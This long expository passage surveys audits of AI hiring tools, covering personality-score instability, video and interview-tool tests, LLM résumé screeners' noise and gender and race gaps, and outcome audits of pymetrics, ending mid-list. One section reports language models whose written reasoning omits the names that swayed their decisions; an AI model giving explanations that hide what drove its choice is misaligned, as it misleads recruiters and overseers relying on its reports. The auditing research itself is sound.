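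Crystal's PDF and plain-text scores might differ because its model changed, rather than because of the file format. Crystal scored the PDFs between November 2020 and January 2021 but the plain text around the start of April. The researchers discount the delay because the text résumés got identical scores again in May. That is good evidence that the model did not change in April, but it might have changed in February or March. The researchers scored Humantic AI's PDF and Word files within minutes of each other, and doing the same with Crystal's PDF and text files would have settled the question.

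When a LinkedIn address was added to résumés, the correlation between the original and new scores was lowest for extraversion, at 0.08. If scores follow a bell curve and an employer shortlists the quarter of applicants who score highest on extraversion, adding the address to every résumé would leave only about 28% of those people on the shortlist, compared with 25% if a new shortlist were drawn at random. Adding the address also raised the median extraversion score from 4.14 to 6.38 and lowered the median dominance score from 6.90 to 5.65, so an employer looking for extraverts would tend to favour people who had included it.

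The paper's main text gives the gap between the two versions as four months, but its table of dates shows about two weeks. Since Humantic AI's scores for unchanged résumés were nearly the same in late March and late April, a model update is a very unlikely explanation.

Crystal scored each person's résumé and LinkedIn profile on the same day, so the passage of time does not explain the low correlations between the two sets of scores. A vendor could reasonably object that people present themselves differently on LinkedIn, and that a human reader might also form two impressions. If so, the vendor should not let employers rank applicants scored from résumés against applicants scored from LinkedIn profiles.

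The last row is the weakest evidence, because the participants may have edited their profiles and the vendors may have updated their models. Humantic AI's scores for 21 Twitter accounts did not change at all over seven to nine months. The model may have been very stable, or the product may have returned stored results, as it did for email addresses.

The paper's results on shifts in score levels also need careful interpretation. It classifies Humantic AI as unstable over a month because median openness fell from 6.15 to 6.13, a difference too small to matter to an employer. It also reports no significant shifts for Crystal, yet lists a p-value of 0.0012 for the difference in influence scores between résumés and LinkedIn profiles, below its own threshold of 0.0025.

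### What instability proves

If the score changes when only the file format changes, the score depends on something irrelevant to the job. Instability also limits how accurate the scores can be. Psychologists often model a test score as a person's true trait plus an error. Suppose that scores from résumés have a correlation of a with the true trait, scores from LinkedIn have a correlation of b, and the two errors are unrelated. Then

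correlation between the two scores = a × b

Crystal's dominance scores from the two sources had a correlation of 0.23. If both sources were equally accurate, the scores from each would have a correlation of only about 0.48 with people's true dominance. If one source reached 0.9, the other could reach only 0.26.

The audit does not show why the scores changed. The software that extracts text from a PDF may have put columns in the wrong order, so that Crystal's model received different text. Or file format may have happened to predict personality in the training data, which would make it a shortcut. Neither company published its training data, so outsiders can't tell which. The LinkedIn address instead led Humantic AI to fetch another document. A vendor would have to repair the text extraction in the first case, rebalance the training data in the second, and stop letting that document override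 the résumé in the third.

A stable score can still depend on a shortcut. A tool that scored applicants only by the name of their college would have a correlation of 1 in every row of the table, because the name is the same in a PDF and a Word file, on a résumé and on LinkedIn, and this month and next. The formula would not expose the shortcut, because it assumes unrelated errors and here both scores contain the same error. Humantic AI's good result on file formats therefore doesn't show which parts of a résumé its scores depend on. An auditor has to change the content to find out, as researchers have since done with résumé software built on language models. An unstable tool can also have acceptable impact ratios if it raises and lowers scores about equally in every group.

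The audit covered a narrow group of applicants and the products as they were in 2020 and 2021. The researchers did not test the match scores that employers use to rank applicants, because they did not know how employers defined an ideal candidate or what cut-off employers used, so they could not estimate how many people would have lost an interview.

### Glasses, a headscarf and a bookshelf

Journalists have run simpler tests on software that scores job interviews. In February 2021 the Bavarian public broadcaster, Bayerischer Rundfunk, published an investigation of Retorio, a Munich company whose software estimated the Big Five personality traits from applicants' videos. The broadcaster's *Blackbox Reporting* (2023) describes how its reporters made several hundred test clips. In some, an actress gave the same answers in the same style while wearing different outfits. For others, video producers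 altered recordings of a diverse group of people, changing one thing at a time.

According to Inverse's *A bookshelf in your job screening video makes you more hirable*, the software rated the actress less conscientious when she wore glasses and much less neurotic when she wore a headscarf. Darkening a Black woman's video made the software rate her less agreeable and more neurotic. Adding a bookshelf or a picture behind an Asian man made it rate him much more conscientious and considerably less neurotic. Changes to the sound had little effect.

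The bookshelf result is more convincing because the man's face, voice and words were identical in both versions, while an actress can't repeat a performance perfectly. Neither account gives the size of the changes or the results of submitting the same clip twice, so the effects are hard to compare with ordinary variation. The New York audit is stronger on both points.

Retorio replied that the assessment takes such factors into account, "just like in a normal job interview". Human interviewers do react to glasses and backgrounds, and the software may have been imitating them. In *Template interal Employees*, a letter for customers to send to their staff, Retorio described the product as showing applicants "through the eyes of several 1000 recruiters". If the training labels were recruiters' impressions, a bookshelf may well have predicted them. The labels would then be part of the problem,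 as they were when a US health program used patients' costs to measure their need for care.

Retorio marketed its product as more than a forecast of recruiters' impressions. Its founders told Munich Startup that a short video was enough to "reliably recognize" important personality traits. Its product page offered a personality profile "irrespective of gender, age & ethnicity", and the template letter promised to eliminate discrimination, sexism and racism from recruiting. A headscarf often indicates a woman's religion, so a score that changes with it is difficult to reconcile with those promises. In its reply, Retorio accepted the journalists' finding and defended the change in score by pointing to the human prejudices that the product was supposed to remove.

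Retorio's co-founder Christoph Hohenberger later said the software assisted recruiters and did not filter applicants automatically. Using it this way may limit the harm from a wrong score, but it doesn't make the score more accurate.

*Does AI Debias Recruitment?* (Drage and Mackereth, 2022) objects to such products more broadly, arguing that vendors misunderstand race and gender when they treat them as attributes that a developer can strip out of a system. The paper draws its evidence from marketing materials, so it covers what the companies promised and not how the software worked. The University of Cambridge's *Personality Machine* lets anyone see the effect itself. It scores a person's face on the Big Five, and the scores change with new lighting or a pair of glasses. It is a teaching tool and doesn't test any vendor's model. Retorio has since promoted its technology as a platform for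 training staff, though its website has also explained how to invite job candidates.

### Interviews answered in German

For *We tested AI interview tools. Here's what we found* (MIT Technology Review, 2021), two journalists advertised a fake office job on two interview platforms, MyInterview and Curious Thing. One of the journalists, Hilke Schellmann, who also worked on the New York audit, then applied for it.

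Curious Thing interviewed her by phone and gave her 8.5 out of 9 for English competency when she answered normally. She then did the interview twice more, answering every question by reading aloud a German Wikipedia article about psychometrics, and scored 6 out of 9 both times. She also read the German article to MyInterview, which transcribed it as meaningless English beginning "So humidity is desk a beat-up". MyInterview rated her a 73% match for the job, which placed her in the top half of the people the journalists had asked to apply.

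In these tests, unlike the bookshelf test, the journalists changed what should affect the score and checked whether the score changed enough, much as researchers removed the lungs from chest X-rays. They used one speaker and one text, so they could not estimate how often the tools fail. Even a single case is damaging for Curious Thing, though, because an English competency test is partly meant to identify people who are not speaking English, which makes German answers a fair input.

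The MyInterview result is harder to interpret because the article gives no score for the same candidate answering in English. A psychologist working with the company said that the algorithm had inferred personality traits from her voice, not her words. If so, her words may have contributed little to the 73% score. Fred Oswald, a professor of organizational psychology at Rice University, told the journalists that employers can't use intonation as data for hiring. An auditor could check the company's explanation by having several people read the same answers, then having one person read good and bad answers in the same tone.

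Curious Thing's co-founder Han Xu called the result "an extremely valuable data point" and said it was the first time anyone had tested the system in German. The company could have run the same test with one phone call before selling the product.

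## Résumé screeners built on language models

Newer screening software often sends each résumé to a large language model, a program that is trained on vast amounts of text and follows instructions written in ordinary language. The vendor writes these instructions, called the prompt, and usually includes the job advertisement and a request for a score. A language model normally chooses each word partly at random, so it can give the same résumé different scores on different runs. By contrast, the personality tools in the New York stability audit gave almost identical scores to a résumé submitted twice.

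### Ten copies of the same applicant

In January and February 2026 the campaign group Privacy International tested two such products, Manatal and Talenteria. It signed up for free trials as an employer, which gave it black-box access. The group published the results in *Humanless Resources* (July 2026) and the procedure in its *Technical Annex* (2026).

1. Staff created ten identical listings for a legal officer and ten for a technologist, using the group's own past advertisements.
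2. For each role, a staff member wrote a plain résumé of their real education and work history. Ten identical test candidates submitted it, one to each listing.
3. All ten candidates then applied to the first listing.
4. ChatGPT wrote another résumé from a list of the person's previous jobs and the full text of the listing. The ten candidates repeated step 2 with this version.

The table shows the scores from steps 2 and 4.

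| Product and role | Human-written résumé | ChatGPT résumé |
|---|---|---|
| Talenteria, legal officer (out of 10) | 5.5–7.23 | About 8.7–9.2 |
| Talenteria, technologist (out of 10) | 1.9–3.3 | 4.4–4.57 |
| Manatal, technologist | 28% for eight of the ten copies | 55–78% |

(The range for the legal officer's ChatGPT résumé is worked out from two differences that Privacy International reports.)

The variation was large enough to affect decisions. When the group set Talenteria to reject candidates scoring below 6, two of the ten identical legal officer candidates had earlier scores that should have failed them. Talenteria also scored video interviews, and the same scripted answers for the legal job received scores between 4.9 and 6.0. That range is weaker evidence of randomness in the model, because a person can't deliver a script identically each time and the software sometimes repeated a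 question.

### Telling noise from a cue

Talenteria has given identical copies of a résumé scores more than 1.1 points apart. So if an auditor submitted the legal officer's résumé once with a man's name and once with a woman's, and the scores were 6.9 and 5.8, that difference alone would not show discrimination.

The auditor therefore has to measure the noise first, by scoring an unchanged résumé many times. In ten draws from a bell curve, the highest and lowest are on average about 3.1 standard deviations apart, so a range of 1.73 points suggests a standard deviation σ of about 0.56. If the auditor scores each version k times and compares the averages, the noise in the difference has a standard deviation of

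σ × √(2/k)

| Runs of each version | Difference that noise alone stays within 95% of the time |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 points |
| 10 | 0.5 points |
| 30 | 0.3 points |
| 100 | 0.16 points |

If a name shifted the score by 0.3 points, an auditor could not see the effect in a single comparison and would need about 55 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

Counting changed decisions doesn't avoid the problem of noise. If noise alone rejects an applicant in 20% of runs, two runs of the same résumé disagree with probability 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 32%. An auditor who changed a name and saw a third of decisions flip couldn't tell from that count whether the name had any effect. But noise flips decisions equally often in both directions, so the auditor can check whether rejections became more common overall.

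By this standard, the difference between Privacy International's two résumés is real. All ten ChatGPT versions of the technologist's résumé scored higher on Talenteria than any of the ten human-written ones. If the two versions had no true difference in score, the chance of this result would be 1 in 184,756.

However, the group tested only one person for each role, and running the same résumé again doesn't reveal what would happen to other people's. If a cue's effect varies between résumés with a standard deviation of τ, and the auditor scores both versions of n résumés k times each, the 95% margin of error for the average effect is

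1.96 × √(τ²/n + 2σ²/(nk))

Suppose τ is 0.5 and the auditor can collect only 100 pairs of scores. The margin of error for applicants in general is 1.0 points if all the pairs come from one résumé, but 0.18 points if they come from 100 different résumés. Scoring each version at least twice is still worthwhile, because otherwise the auditor can't distinguish noise from a cue that helps some applicants and hurts others.

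### Why the ChatGPT résumés did better

The ChatGPT résumés were not better documents. They omitted the names of employers and universities, and the technologist's education section contained only a placeholder for a degree, "if applicable". But ChatGPT had seen the advertisement, and the person who wrote the plain résumé had not tried to copy the advertisement's wording. Talenteria (2026) replied that it doesn't intentionally favour AI-written résumés, and that a résumé tailored to the advertisement may score higher because it contains more matching terms. Privacy International also suggested keyword matching as an explanation.

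This explanation is plausible, but it hardly excuses the product, because copying the advertisement's wording doesn't make an applicant more qualified. An auditor could test the explanation by having a person and a model each write two résumés from the same facts, one with the advertisement's wording and one without it.

Pappalardo (2026), in *Resume optimization with large language models disrupts candidate rankings in recruitment*, studied how tailoring affects a simpler screener, which scores how similar a résumé's text is to the job posting. Three language models rewrote real résumés that predate ChatGPT. After one rewrite, more than half of the top five candidates in a pool of 20 lost their places. Between 37% and 74% of the rewritten sentences had no support in the original résumé. Replacing or removing the unsupported material eliminated nearly all the gain in similarity, but more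 than a third of the original top five were still displaced, so checking applicants' claims would not have restored the original ranking.

A language model may also give higher scores to text it wrote itself. In a test reported by Personnel Today, a screening tool based on ChatGPT gave an average score of 9.4 to résumés that ChatGPT had improved and 8.3 to the originals. But ChatGPT had also added an average of 14 falsehoods to each résumé, so the higher scores may have been for the invented experience.

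Even with the facts held constant, one model may simply write better résumés. An auditor can allow for this by having models A and B each write a résumé from the same facts and then having both models score both résumés:

self-preference = (A's score for A's text − A's score for B's text) − (B's score for A's text − B's score for B's text)

Suppose model A gives its own text 8.0 and B's text 7.4, while model B gives A's text 7.8 and its own 7.6. Both models score A's text higher, so it may well be better written. The gap is 0.6 points when A scores the texts and 0.2 when B does, and the 0.4-point difference is the two models' combined preference for their own writing. Neither Privacy International's test nor the one in Personnel Today used this design, so they show an advantage for particular AI-written résumés but not a preference for the model's own style.

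### Gender without names or pronouns

To find out how much of a product's behaviour comes from the underlying model, researchers send prompts directly to the model. The most common experiment is a name-swap test, a paired perturbation test that changes only the applicant's name. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly*, a 2026 paper on thirteen models, measures the result as a callback gap:

callback gap = [P(yes | male) − P(yes | female)] × 100

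A gap larger than the noise shows that the model relies on the name. It doesn't strictly show that the name is a shortcut, because general-purpose models learn from all kinds of text, and outsiders can't check whether names predicted any hiring label in that text.

*Automating inequality?*, which *PNAS* released on 16 November 2026, reports a larger experiment on both writing and screening résumés. The researchers had six language models generate 35,280 résumés for 98 occupations, or 60 per model and occupation. They varied the applicant's gender in the prompt, kept everything else the same, and then had models score the résumés and recommend salaries. Antipov (2026), in *Топовые нейросети поймали на сексизме и занижении зарплат женщинам в ИТ*, names the six models: OpenAI's GPT 5.4, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, xAI's Grok 4.1, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek 3.2.

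The models more often described women than men as friendly and willing to help colleagues. After the researchers removed names, pronouns and other direct references to gender, a separate program could still identify the intended gender 81% of the time. The wording therefore encodes gender, but a screener might not rely on it, so the researchers tested the effects of stated gender and wording separately. Changing only the stated gender on a résumé could change its score, and so could the wording the model had chosen for a man or a woman.

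The 81% applies to résumés that a model wrote after being told the applicant's gender, so it may not hold for résumés written by people. It may not hold in other languages either. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization* (2026) counted words associated with ambition and with warmth in AI-written German résumés and found no broad difference between men and women. But counting words is a cruder method than using a trained program and could miss subtler patterns.

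Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026) reports that the gender gap in scores was close to zero when averaged over all occupations. But women scored about 2.7% lower than men in occupations where they hold less than 10% of jobs, and higher by about the same amount where they hold more than 80%. Carlos Carrasco Farré, who teaches AI at Toulouse Business School, told SMC España (*El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades*, 2026) that auditors should test each occupation separately, because an audit of averages would approve a biased system.

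In a simulated first round of screening for the most male-dominated occupations, women were 4.8 percentage points less likely than men to get through. A small gap in scores can have this effect because many applicants score near the cut-off. If scores follow a bell curve and half the applicants pass, a gap of only 0.12 standard deviations between men's and women's average scores is enough to produce a 4.8-point difference.

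When the prompt included the applicant's gender, the models also recommended salaries 1.6% lower for women on average, or about $79 less on a monthly salary of $5,000. Instructions to be gender-neutral made little difference to the scores, but instructions to favour women raised women's scores by more than 20%. An employer who adds such an instruction would have to test again to measure its effect.

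In *Generative AI and Labor Market Discrimination*, which appears to be an earlier version of this research, Elass, Gauthier and colleagues (2024) reported bias against women that grew when models both wrote and screened the applications. The later near-zero average may reflect newer models, a different mix of occupations, or both.

### Adding the employer to the prompt

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, examined whether name-swap tests produce the same results when the prompt more closely resembles an employer's. They took real information technology résumés, changed the names to suggest a Black or White man or woman, and asked the model for a yes-or-no interview decision. Every prompt also told the model not to discriminate, in one of four wordings.

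With these simple prompts, the gaps were close to zero. The researchers then added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its public careers page. With Meta's details, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed racial gaps of 6 to 9 percentage points in interview rates. The gap for Mistral Small, a model with public weights, rose from 2 points to 11. Whenever gaps appeared, they favoured Black applicants over White ones and women over men.

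Gaps of similar size remained after the researchers deleted all phrases like the mention of people from all backgrounds in Meta's description. Such phrases might otherwise have explained the direction of the gaps.

Other changes to the prompt had effects that would have been hard to predict. Asking the three commercial models to reason in writing before deciding removed the callback gap, but adding an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates brought it back. The researchers had to use the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet for that condition because Claude 4 Sonnet rejected nearly everyone. A model that rejects every applicant has a callback gap of zero even if it relies heavily on names, so an auditor should also record the scores or loosen the cut-off.

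The researchers searched the models' written reasoning for keywords and had GPT-4o review it, and found no case in which a model gave race or gender as a reason. They looked most closely at 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the name changed, and none of those explanations mentioned the applicant's race or gender. Some of those changes may have been noise, in which case the name had no influence to disclose. But noise can't account for the overall gap of 10 to 11 points in that experiment, so the explanations must have left out something that affected at least some decisions. A recruiter therefore can't rely on a sensible explanation to rule out that the name affected the score.

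The effect also persisted when résumés had no names. The researchers added membership of an alumni network at either a historically Black university (Howard or Morehouse) or a mostly White one in the same city (Georgetown or Emory). The models with public weights favoured the applicants from Howard and Morehouse. The universities also differ in prestige, so this alone doesn't show that the models inferred race. For better evidence, the researchers used a different set of examples to find the direction in the models' internal numbers that separated Black from White applicants, then set every résumé to the midpoint between the two groups along that direction. This greatly reduced the university effect, which suggests that most of it came from race. The edit requires access to the weights, so customers of closed commercial models can't make it.

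### Conflicting results from name swaps

Studies differ on which applicants benefit. *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions* (Rozado, 2026) found that all 22 models tested favoured candidates with female names across 70 professions. VoxDev's *AI in hiring* describes an experiment with about 361,000 fictitious résumés in which models favoured women but disadvantaged Black men, the opposite of Karvonen and Marks' result on race. Carrasco Farré suggests that earlier studies of gender conflicted because opposite effects in different occupations cancelled out. That can't fully explain the conflict, because the *PNAS* study also found that results depended on the model and on whether the prompt stated the gender or only implied it with a name.

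The test format also affects the results. Some researchers ask the model to score one résumé at a time, while others ask it to choose between two in the same prompt, where the order can matter far more than the name. In mixed-gender pairs, *Fragile preferences* found that GPT-4o-mini chose the candidate in its favoured position 92.8% of the time, but chose the woman only 54.8% of the time. If an auditor always listed the woman in the favoured position, the model would appear to have an overwhelming preference for women. Running every pair in both orders removes this error and also exposes the position bias, which is unfair to applicants regardless of gender.

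### From the bare model to the product

A vendor adds its own prompt, filters and rules to the language model, and any of these can change how a cue affects the result. One employer, Forthstar, tells applicants in its *Automated Screening Notice* that it removes personal identifiers before sending their data to OpenAI. If the filter works, a name-swap test on the model alone overstates the effect of names on Forthstar's applicants. But the filtered text may still mention a university or a women's sports team, and the experiments above give an auditor good reason to vary those details next.

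A reassuring result from a bare model is less likely to hold for a screener built on it. In Karvonen and Marks' tests, models that showed little bias under simple prompts developed large gaps between demographic groups once the prompt described an employer. Their prompts mostly lacked the detailed job descriptions that a commercial screener normally includes, so the size and direction of these gaps may not hold in deployment either.

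Other faults exist only in the product, so experiments on OpenAI's models could not have revealed them. After Privacy International set its threshold in Talenteria, the software rejected two technologists with a score of 2.83 but not others with the same score, and it left three of the legal officers unsorted.

Products also change quickly. Talenteria said it used GPT-4-generation models during the tests and has since moved to the GPT-5 family. It now extracts specific criteria from each job description instead of using broad categories such as skills and education, and it lets recruiters override the score. It releases a new version about once a month, and some customers can choose their own OpenAI model. Manatal did not reply to Privacy International. The published scores are therefore evidence about the two products as they were in early 2026, and an employer buying Talenteria now would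 need new scores.

An employer could get them from a trial account before screening any real applicant, provided the account has the same model, criteria and threshold the employer will use. With the noise and variation assumed earlier, scoring 100 résumés twice with a cue and twice without it would take 400 submissions and measure the average effect to within about 0.15 points on Talenteria's ten-point scale. The employer would have to look at each occupation separately and repeat the test whenever the vendor changed the model or the prompt.

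## The pymetrics hiring models and audits that count outcomes

The screening company pymetrics, founded in 2013, used software that scored people on how they played online games, so an auditor could not test it by changing one line of a résumé and scoring it again. Most of what is known about its models comes from two studies that the company cooperated with. One inspected the code that checked new models for differences between racial groups and between the sexes. The other was an outcome audit, which counted the recommendations that applicants of different races had received.

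### How pymetrics built a model

pymetrics adapted its 12 core games from psychological studies to measure traits such as planning ability and processing speed. In one game, players popped balloons, which was supposed to reveal their appetite for risk. Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (2021), describe how the company turned the results into a separate model for each client.

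1. At least 50 of the client's current employees in the role, chosen for their good performance, played the games. The software reduced each person's play to 64 numbers, or features.
2. pymetrics drew a comparison group from its database of past players.
3. A learning program looked for the combination of features that best separated the employees from the comparison group.
4. pymetrics tried out candidate models on a third group, usually more than 10,000 past players who had reported their race and sex. The program searched for a set of features that predicted well and gave an impact ratio of at least 0.8 for every group. If it found none, pymetrics did not release a model.
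5. The finished model gave each applicant a score between 0 and 1. In the company's standard analysis, a score below 0.5 meant "do not recommend".

About 42% of applications fell below that line. A position received 2,404 applications on average, so an employer was unlikely to look at applicants pymetrics had not recommended.

The training label recorded whether somebody already worked for the client, which is only a rough guide to whether an applicant would do the job well. Any feature that distinguished the employees from the comparison group could raise an applicant's score. If the employees had played the games on fast office computers and the comparison group on old phones, reaction times would have helped to separate the two groups. pymetrics did adjust for differences between its website and its mobile app. The employee groups were also small. With 64 features, about three would differ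 between the two groups at the 5% significance level by chance alone.

### The audit that pymetrics paid for

Wilson and colleagues audited this process in the summer of 2020. pymetrics paid for the audit through a grant to Northeastern University, which received all the money before the auditors delivered their findings. Four pymetrics employees co-authored the published paper, but the auditors kept control of the methods and results.

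The auditors had far more than black-box access. pymetrics gave them its source code, a blank copy of the template its data scientists used, and the completed templates from seven client projects, one of them with all its data. They used these to check whether the code calculated impact ratios correctly, whether models took race or sex as an input, whether a client could get a biased model past the checks, whether staff could release one by mistake, and whether the handling of missing data distorted the results.

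To test the software, the auditors invented groups of employees, including some made up largely of White men. The software either found a model that passed the 0.8 test or failed to produce one. The software did not stop data scientists from uploading an unchecked model, but company rules required a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist.

Missing data looked like a more serious problem. Black players had more missing values than other groups, and pymetrics filled each gap with the median for all players, which might not suit Black players. The auditors tried several other ways of filling the gaps, and the one model they could test still passed. They concluded that pymetrics had passed the audit.

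That conclusion is well supported for the questions they asked. But they had agreed in advance not to question the 0.8 rule or examine combinations such as Black women, and they did not investigate whether the games predict job performance. They also could not establish whether the past players in step 4 resembled the people who would apply for a particular job. A model that treats the groups equally in a broad sample of past players can still treat them unequally among applicants for one finance job. pymetrics told the auditors that it rechecked its models every year on real applicants and replaced any that failed. Wilson and colleagues considered this a reasonable safeguard, but it was outside the scope of their audit.

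The audit found features that could serve as proxies for race and sex. In the project with full data, 18% to 33% of the comparisons of a feature between two racial groups showed a significant difference, depending on the statistical test, as did 30% to 47% of the comparisons between men and women. *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, the longer report on the audit by Wilson, Mislove and colleagues, says that data scientists saw how strongly each feature correlated with race and sex before training, and could drop the most strongly correlated ones. The model in that project used 44 features and had an AUC of 0.72.

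### Counting recommendations at 1,746 positions

Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, examined what happened to real applicants. pymetrics provided records of 4,197,168 applications from 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers from December 2018 to December 2022. The company could ask the researchers to remove confidential information but could not veto their findings.

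They tested each position separately, using two conditions that US regulators apply. A group suffers adverse impact if its impact ratio is below 0.8 and the difference is too large to put down to chance. For the second condition they calculated

z = (s₁ − s₂) / √[ p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) ]

where s₁ is the selection rate of the most-selected group, s₂ is the rate of the group in question, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants, and p is the selection rate of the two groups combined. A value of at least 1.96 counts as significant. If a model recommends 60 of 100 applicants from one group and 30 of 100 from another, the ratio is 0.5 and z is 4.3. With 6 of 10 and 3 of 10 the ratio is the same, but z is only 1.3, so the position would not count.

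Even if no model treated Black applicants differently, about 19 of 772 positions would show a significant result against them by chance. Bommasani and colleagues therefore applied the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which the New York auditors had used on personality scores. The correction limits the expected share of false alarms among significant results to 5%.

| Group | Recommended, all positions pooled | Positions tested | Adverse impact, before correction | Adverse impact, after correction |
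|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 53.3% | 883 | 75 (8.5%) | 47 (5.3%) |
| Black | 52.5% | 772 | 136 (17.6%) | 82 (10.6%) |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 748 | 46 (6.1%) | 6 (0.8%) |
| White | 58.3% | 877 | 17 (1.9%) | 4 (0.5%) |

Among the positions with enough data, 10.6% showed adverse impact against Black applicants. The pooled impact ratio for Black applicants is 52.5/58.3, or 0.90, which would draw no scrutiny. Researchers at pymetrics had earlier published similarly reassuring pooled figures.

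The corrected figures are the right ones for judging the vendor as a whole. But an employer with a single position runs a single test and has no reason to correct for other employers' tests. Bommasani and colleagues make a similar point about regulators, who may choose to investigate one employer.

The failures were substantial. The 82 positions received 39,986 applications from Black applicants, a quarter of all the applications Black applicants submitted. If the models had recommended these applicants as often as the most-selected group, they would have recommended another 11,513 applications, so the average gap at these positions was about 29 percentage points. The corresponding gap for Asian applicants was about 25 points, across 115,317 applications.

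Adverse impact against Black applicants appeared in 16.7% of computing and mathematical positions and 3.1% of sales positions. Adverse impact by sex was much rarer, appearing against women in 17 positions and against men in one. For Black women, one of the combinations the 2020 audit left out, 44% of applications went to positions with adverse impact against them. That figure is somewhat inflated, because dividing people into more groups makes it more likely that one group has an unusually high selection rate by chance, and every other group's ratio is calculated from that rate.

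### How pooling hides a difference

Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, a summary by the researchers, explains the effect of pooling with a tool that favours Black applicants for warehouse jobs and rejects them for finance jobs. With invented numbers:

| Position | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Lower rate divided by higher |
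|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 60 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 0.50 |
| Finance | 30 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.50 |
| Both, pooled | 90 of 200 | 90 of 200 | 1.00 |

Both models fail badly, in opposite directions, and the pooled ratio is perfect.

Pooling positions can also make a fair product look unfair. Suppose one position accepts 80% of every group and another accepts 20%. If 80 of 100 Black applicants apply for the harder position and 80 of 100 White applicants apply for the easier one, the pooled acceptance rates are 32% for Black applicants and 68% for White applicants, a ratio of 0.47.

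Bana, one of the researchers, said in Smith's *Q&A* (2026) that the warehouse and finance example is "roughly the pattern we found", but the published figures fit it only loosely. Adverse impact against White applicants was rare, so few positions showed the reverse of the disparity against Black applicants. That disparity was probably hidden in the pooled rates mostly by dilution, since three-quarters of Black applicants' applications went to positions that the test did not flag. The mix of jobs also hid some of it. Closing the gap at the 82 positions would have raised the pooled rate for Black applicants by about 7.4 points, to nearly 60%, which is above the White rate. Something elsewhere must therefore have offset part of the gap, perhaps that Black applicants more often chose positions with high pass rates.

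pymetrics had already accepted that the position was the right unit. The testing procedure quoted in the longer audit report begins by selecting the data for one position and location, and ends by repeating the test for every other combination. Guidance on New York City's audit law, by contrast, appears to let auditors merge data from several employers.

### Applicants whose race nobody recorded

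Only 40% of applicants had reported their race. Bommasani and colleagues tested a position only if at least 30 applicants had done so, which left 772 of the 1,746 positions for the test on Black applicants. The 10.6% is a share of those 772, and nobody knows the figure for the rest.

pymetrics had told the 2020 auditors that more than 75% of players filled in its demographic survey. The likeliest reason for the difference is that employers decided whether pymetrics could ask. If so, an employer could make its own positions impossible to check by declining.

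Bommasani and colleagues expect that they have underestimated the total adverse impact, because their count is missing some affected applicants and positions. That is reasonable, but it doesn't follow that the percentage is also too low, since the employers who refused the survey may have had better or worse models than the others.

The applicants also came from many countries. London was the most common city, and more than half of applicants had no country on record. US employment rules do not cover all these jobs, so not all 82 positions are potential violations of US law. If a position drew applicants from several countries, differences between those countries might explain part of a gap between racial groups.

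### What the vendor has said

Harver, another hiring-software company, bought pymetrics in August 2022 and called it "the leader in unbiased soft skills assessments" in the announcement. In a paper on Harver's website, pymetrics (2023) says that it removes bias from each algorithm before use, to comply with the rules of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the US agency that enforces employment discrimination law.

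Harver did not respond when Fortune asked about the 2026 study (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’*), and Marketplace could not reach pymetrics. The public therefore has no explanation from the vendor of why models that passed its own test failed at so many positions. Real applicants may have differed from the past players in step 4, or the annual checks may have been too slow or too lenient. The study doesn't report whether pymetrics had withdrawn any of the 82 models, and its data end four months after the sale, so it provides little evidence about what Harver sells now.

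### What a gap in outcomes says about shortcuts

The pymetrics data support a stronger conclusion than most outcome audits do, because the models received only game results. If an employer's records show that fewer Black applicants got interviews, the cause could be the software, a recruiter or a requirement in the advertisement. The pymetrics recommendations came directly from the models, so the difference between groups must have come from how people played or how pymetrics processed their results.

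The audit doesn't identify that feature. Bana told Smith that she had no causal evidence, but guessed that behaviour in the games was a proxy for race. For example, she said that taking risks in the balloon game looks different to somebody living in poverty. She also suspected that the employees used for training were not very diverse. Together these would produce a shortcut. If most of the 50 employees were White and White players tended to pump the balloons further, pumping further would predict the label even if it made no difference to the work.

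Bold players might also be better at the job, in which case the feature would be legitimate but the adverse impact would remain. The researchers had no measure of job performance, so their results don't show whether the feature is legitimate or a shortcut. For much the same reason, US law treats adverse impact as the start of an inquiry. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, writes that the question for any screening device under the Civil Rights Act is "does it actually measure what the job requires?"

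The researchers had no records of how the same employers would have chosen without the software, so the study also does not show that the software made hiring less fair. Stanford HAI nevertheless writes in its summary that such tools "increase racial bias".

A shortcut that affects every recorded group equally doesn't show up in an impact ratio. Suppose an old phone slows people's reactions in the games and cuts their chance of being recommended from 60% to 30%, and 10% of every racial group has one. Then 57% of each group is recommended and every ratio is 1.0, but three in every hundred applicants have lost a recommendation because of their phone. Lenders who compare approval rates between groups miss this kind of shortcut too.

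Bommasani and colleagues also checked whether the same people were rejected for every position they applied to, which might reveal some of these cases. Models for different employers used many of the same features, and pymetrics reused a person's results for up to 330 days. Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% were recommended for none of them. If each position had independently turned away 42% of applicants, the figure would have been 3%. Models that shared a shortcut would have this effect, but so would models that measured a real ability many jobs require.

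The researchers contrast this with an experiment that sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies, where repeated rejection was no more common than it would be if each company decided independently. But the experimenters had made the fictitious applicants about equally attractive, which weakens the comparison because employers had no weak candidates to agree on rejecting.

### Rerunning the models on stored games

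A paired perturbation test could find the feature responsible. The models always give the same output for the same input, and pymetrics had kept the inputs. For another part of the study, the company ran 495 of its models on a random sample of 1,000 past applicants and obtained results for 939 of them. Each of the 939 would have received a recommendation from at least 52 models.

The same arrangement would allow an auditor to change the inputs:

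1. Choose a position with adverse impact and run its model on the stored results of everybody who applied.
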